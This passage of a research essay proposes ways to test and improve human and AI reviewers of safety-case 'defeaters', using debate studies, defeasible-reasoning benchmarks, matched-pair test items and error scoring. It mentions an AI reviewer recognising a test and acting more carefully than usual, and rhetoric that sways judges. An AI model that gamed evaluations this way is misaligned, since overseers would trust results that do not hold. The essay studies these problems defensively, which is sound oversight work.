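Carro and colleagues also let groups of judges discuss their answers. In groups of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups. A panel may therefore need to protect a reviewer who alone wants to keep a defeater open, for instance by recording each person's verdict before the discussion.

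How debaters present their arguments can also change the result. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or misleading early emphasis. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The few people who based their verdicts on inconsistencies in the arguments were swayed less.

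Checking the claims seems to matter for AI judges too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points when a critic was added. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

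The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judges also checked far less once they had a critic, and summarised its opinion as if it were testimony. Further rounds of argument didn't help in any pairing, so one independent critique may be enough. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped when they deliberately weakened the judge, but that was during training.

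The judges in these experiments had to decide which side was right or whether an answer was correct. They couldn't reply that the evidence didn't settle the matter, an option that matters in a safety review. Someone who is good at picking the better of two arguments might still close a defeater because the developers argued better than the critic, even though neither had enough evidence.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when an exception appears

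Keeping a defeater open also requires defeasible reasoning. Since 2020, researchers have tested models on such reasoning by asking whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. In an example from *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), people on a stage are presumably performing for an audience, but this becomes less likely if they are at a rehearsal.

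In an early test, reported in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT could follow simple chains of rules but did not handle conflicting rules as defeasible logic requires. In particular, it had trouble when neither a statement nor its opposite could be proved, which is close to the "unsupported" value in Assurance 2.0.

*DERELAB* (2026) tests models on a series of updates, with a formally verified answer at every turn. Several models correctly recognised that an update weakened the conclusion but didn't revise it. A reviewer who made the same mistake would agree that cloud is relevant but leave the drone's sensor defeater closed. A test therefore has to record both whether a reviewer notices an objection and whether they then revise the conclusion.

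Another approach is to compare a model's ranking of arguments with the ranking from a formal theory, which calculates each argument's strength from the arguments that attack and support it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) did this with two sets of debates. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, matched the theory's ranking about as closely as the average of four general-purpose models on one set and less closely than all four on the other. Agreement with the theory shows that a model can follow the structure of a debate, but the calculation takes the attacks and supports as given and doesn't test whether any of the arguments are true.

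*ArgGYM* (2026) is a newer benchmark for structured defeasible reasoning, and a program checks its answers. Such benchmarks can produce unlimited new examples, but they do little to test whether a model understands that a test flight in clear weather is weak evidence about flying in cloud.

### A test with matched pairs

A direct test could combine several of these methods, though nobody has run it. Each item would consist of a defeater, the supporting documents and a response from the developers. The response would have two versions, one that settles the defeater and one that only sounds as if it does.

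For the drone, the defeater might be that it misses more than one aircraft in 100 in cloud. In both versions, the developers report 400 encounters in cloud without a miss and attach the flight logs. According to the logs, the flights took place in cloud in the adequate version, but on clear days at a site known for cloud in the inadequate version. If the drone missed one aircraft in 100, it would get through 400 encounters without a miss only about 2% of the time, so the adequate version is good evidence against the defeater. The inadequate version has almost no bearing on it.

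The test would work as follows:

1. Engineers collect defeaters with good answers, then alter one detail of each answer so that it no longer settles the defeater. McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs are a precedent. *LOGicalThought* (2025) does something similar with statements of the form "this holds unless", where the exception is true in one version and false in the other.
2. Other experts judge each version without knowing which one the engineers altered. The organisers set aside any pair on which the experts disagree.
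3. Each reviewer sees only one version from each pair, because comparing the two would reveal the altered detail. Half of the responses are adequate, and both versions have the same length and tone.
4. The reviewer closes the defeater or leaves it open, gives a probability that the response settles it, and names the evidence behind the decision.
5. When a reviewer leaves a defeater open, the developers reply again with new wording but no new evidence. The organisers record whether the reviewer gives way.

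The last step is to test whether the reviewer keeps the doubt open under pressure. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) has a useful design, with rebuttals that range from complete reasoning to a short, confident contradiction. Some pairs could also include a response that settles only part of the defeater, which the reviewer should then split into a settled part and an open one.

The organisers would count a defeater as correctly left open only if the reviewer named the real problem. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected the clear-day flights as evidence because the report had no page numbers would get credit for reaching the right verdict by luck.

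### Scoring the verdicts

The test should report two error rates. The rate of wrongly closed defeaters is the share of inadequate responses that the reviewer accepted. The rate of needless objections is the share of adequate responses that the reviewer rejected. With 100 responses of each kind, some hypothetical reviewers might do as follows:

| Reviewer | Wrongly closed | Needless objections | Correct overall |
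|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Leaves everything open | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Trusting | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 75% |
| Suspicious | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 75% |

The trusting and suspicious reviewers are equally accurate overall, but the trusting one lets through four times as many bad answers.

The probabilities need a score of their own. A common choice is the mean squared error, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the response settles the defeater and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If half the responses are adequate, a reviewer who always reports 90% confidence in closure scores:

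½ × (0.9 − 1)² + ½ × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.005 + 0.405 = 0.41

A reviewer who can't tell good responses from bad ones can still score 0.25 by always saying 50%. A reviewer who can't tell them apart but answers confidently gets a worse score. A useful reviewer has to score below 0.25.

A reviewer with a good score can still contribute to closing doubts that should stay open. Suppose a reviewer gives 90% to every adequate response and 60% to every inadequate one. The reviewer scores 0.185 and ranks every adequate response above every inadequate one. But if the team closes every defeater whose response gets more than 50%, it will also close all those with inadequate responses.

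The threshold for closing a defeater should depend on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly closing a defeater is *c* times as bad as raising a needless objection, closing is worthwhile only when the probability that the response settles the defeater is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). For *c* = 9, the threshold is 90%. People will disagree about the value of *c* for a mid-air collision, but stating one is better than leaving each reviewer to choose a threshold privately.

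Real safety cases won't have equal numbers of good and bad responses to defeaters. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are adequate, and a reviewer makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time. The reviewer will close 82 defeaters, one of them wrongly, and leave 18 open. Nine of the open ones will already have adequate responses, so developers may come to think that the reviewer is often wrong, even though the reviewer caught nine of the ten bad responses. Reviewers should also know the proportion of good responses in the test, because someone used to mostly good responses could otherwise seem overconfident.

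A test also needs enough pairs to estimate a reviewer's error rate precisely. If a reviewer wrongly closes 10 of 100 inadequate responses, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. If the reviewer wrongly closes 1 of 10, the range is about 2% to 40%. A test the size of Rebuttal Bench would be too small to compare two good reviewers.

### What the test would miss

Test designers can plant only flaws they can think of, so a reviewer might catch every mismatch between a report and its logs yet overlook a kind of failure that nobody in the field has recognised. McAleese and colleagues also found that planted bugs were harder to spot and more serious, on average, than natural ones. It would help to add defeaters that people wrongly closed in real cases, such as those that accident inquiries uncover, but a model might know the famous accidents from its training data.

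Excluding disputed pairs makes the answers more reliable but removes some of the most important cases. Experts may disagree about a response because they differ on how much residual risk is tolerable, or because the evidence is new. The organisers could keep these pairs in a separate group and check whether reviewers recognise the dispute. A confident verdict either way would suggest that a reviewer had missed it.

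An AI reviewer might also recognise the test and be more careful than usual. METR raised this problem about Anthropic's alignment tests. Small inconsistencies in the altered responses could reveal the test. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models had difficulty, but larger ones did better, so the organisers would need to repeat the check with models as capable as the reviewer.

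Another precaution is to plant a few unmarked test items in ordinary review work. If a reviewer wrongly closes far more defeaters on these items than in the announced test, the announced result is too optimistic. Someone independent would have to keep a list of the planted responses and remove them before anyone relied on the safety case.

The test starts with a defeater that somebody has already written down, so it can't measure how well a reviewer finds new ones. A reviewer with a high score might have kept the Nimrod's hazard H73 open, but could still have missed the lack of fire suppression, which the aircraft's safety case left out.

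### Training reviewers or changing the procedure

A team can also change what reviewers must do before they close a defeater, most simply by requiring a written reason each time. The reason should state which part of the defeater the response covers, which evidence supports the response, and what that evidence would have looked like if the defeater were true. For the drone's camera limit, a reviewer who tried to write such a reason would have nothing to say about cloud.

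A written reason is easy to invent, especially for a language model, so it has to be checkable. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) lets an AI checker call a reviewer's criticism refuted only if the checker quotes at least eight consecutive words from the paper under review and software confirms that the quotation is there. To call the criticism valid, the checker must list at least three terms it searched for. The software check prevents invented quotations, but a real quotation may still fail to answer the criticism.

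Requiring evidence for objections is riskier. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a critique counts only if it includes evidence that a verifier can check and uphold. This would remove many needless objections. But in a safety case the developers have to show that the system is safe, and a reviewer may have good reason to worry without being able to prove a flaw. The method partly allows for this, because a critic may also object that an answer omits steps needed to verify it. A safety team could use the rule to decide which objections to investigate first, as long as it kept the rest on record.

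Formal records can keep an unanswered objection from disappearing. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) turns a paper, its reviews and the authors' rebuttal into a graph of arguments, and a program recalculates the status of each claim after every round. In one example, the authors supplied missing evidence for one claim, and its status changed to justified. They didn't answer an objection about memory use, so the claim it challenged stayed defeated. Like the software for Assurance 2.0, the program can't determine whether an answer is good.

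Reviewers also need to know what each label means. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) uses an AI judge to label each reply to a demand as answered, conceded, partial or dropped. "Answered" means only that the reply engages with the demand and gives some reason or evidence, which may be wrong. A team that treated "answered" as "closed" would wrongly close every defeater that had received a relevant but mistaken reply.

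Some evidence suggests that wording alone can change what models do. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models engineering problems about beams, some of them flawed so that one of the requested answers was invalid. Under the original rule for declining, a model that declined to give the invalid answer also had to withhold three valid ones. Rewording that rule made the models reject significantly more of the flawed problems.

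Letting the models decline each answer separately produced only four more rejections, which could be chance. But in all 14 cases where Claude Opus 5 declined under this rule, it withheld only the invalid answer and got the other three right. A Defeater Card with one status for an objection with several parts has a similar problem, because it can't show that only some parts are unresolved. The experiment was small and its problems had exact solutions, so it gives a reason to try separate statuses in safety reviews but doesn't prove that they work there.

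Organisers could use the matched pairs to compare training with procedure. They would randomly assign reviewers to training, the written-reason rule, both or neither. The training would need different pairs from the test, preferably about different systems, or reviewers might only learn to spot the kinds of flaw the designers tend to use. Human reviewers could benefit too, since practising on the pairs would give them feedback that real reviews lack.

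Until someone runs that comparison, changing the procedure seems the better first step. It costs less than training, applies to both people and AI models, and leaves a record that others can inspect. Because the new procedure can become a formality, a second reviewer should recheck a random sample of closures without seeing the first verdict. If ten of 200 closures were wrong, a sample of 40 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. The second reviewer might still miss the mistake, and the matched-pair test could be used to estimate how likely that is.
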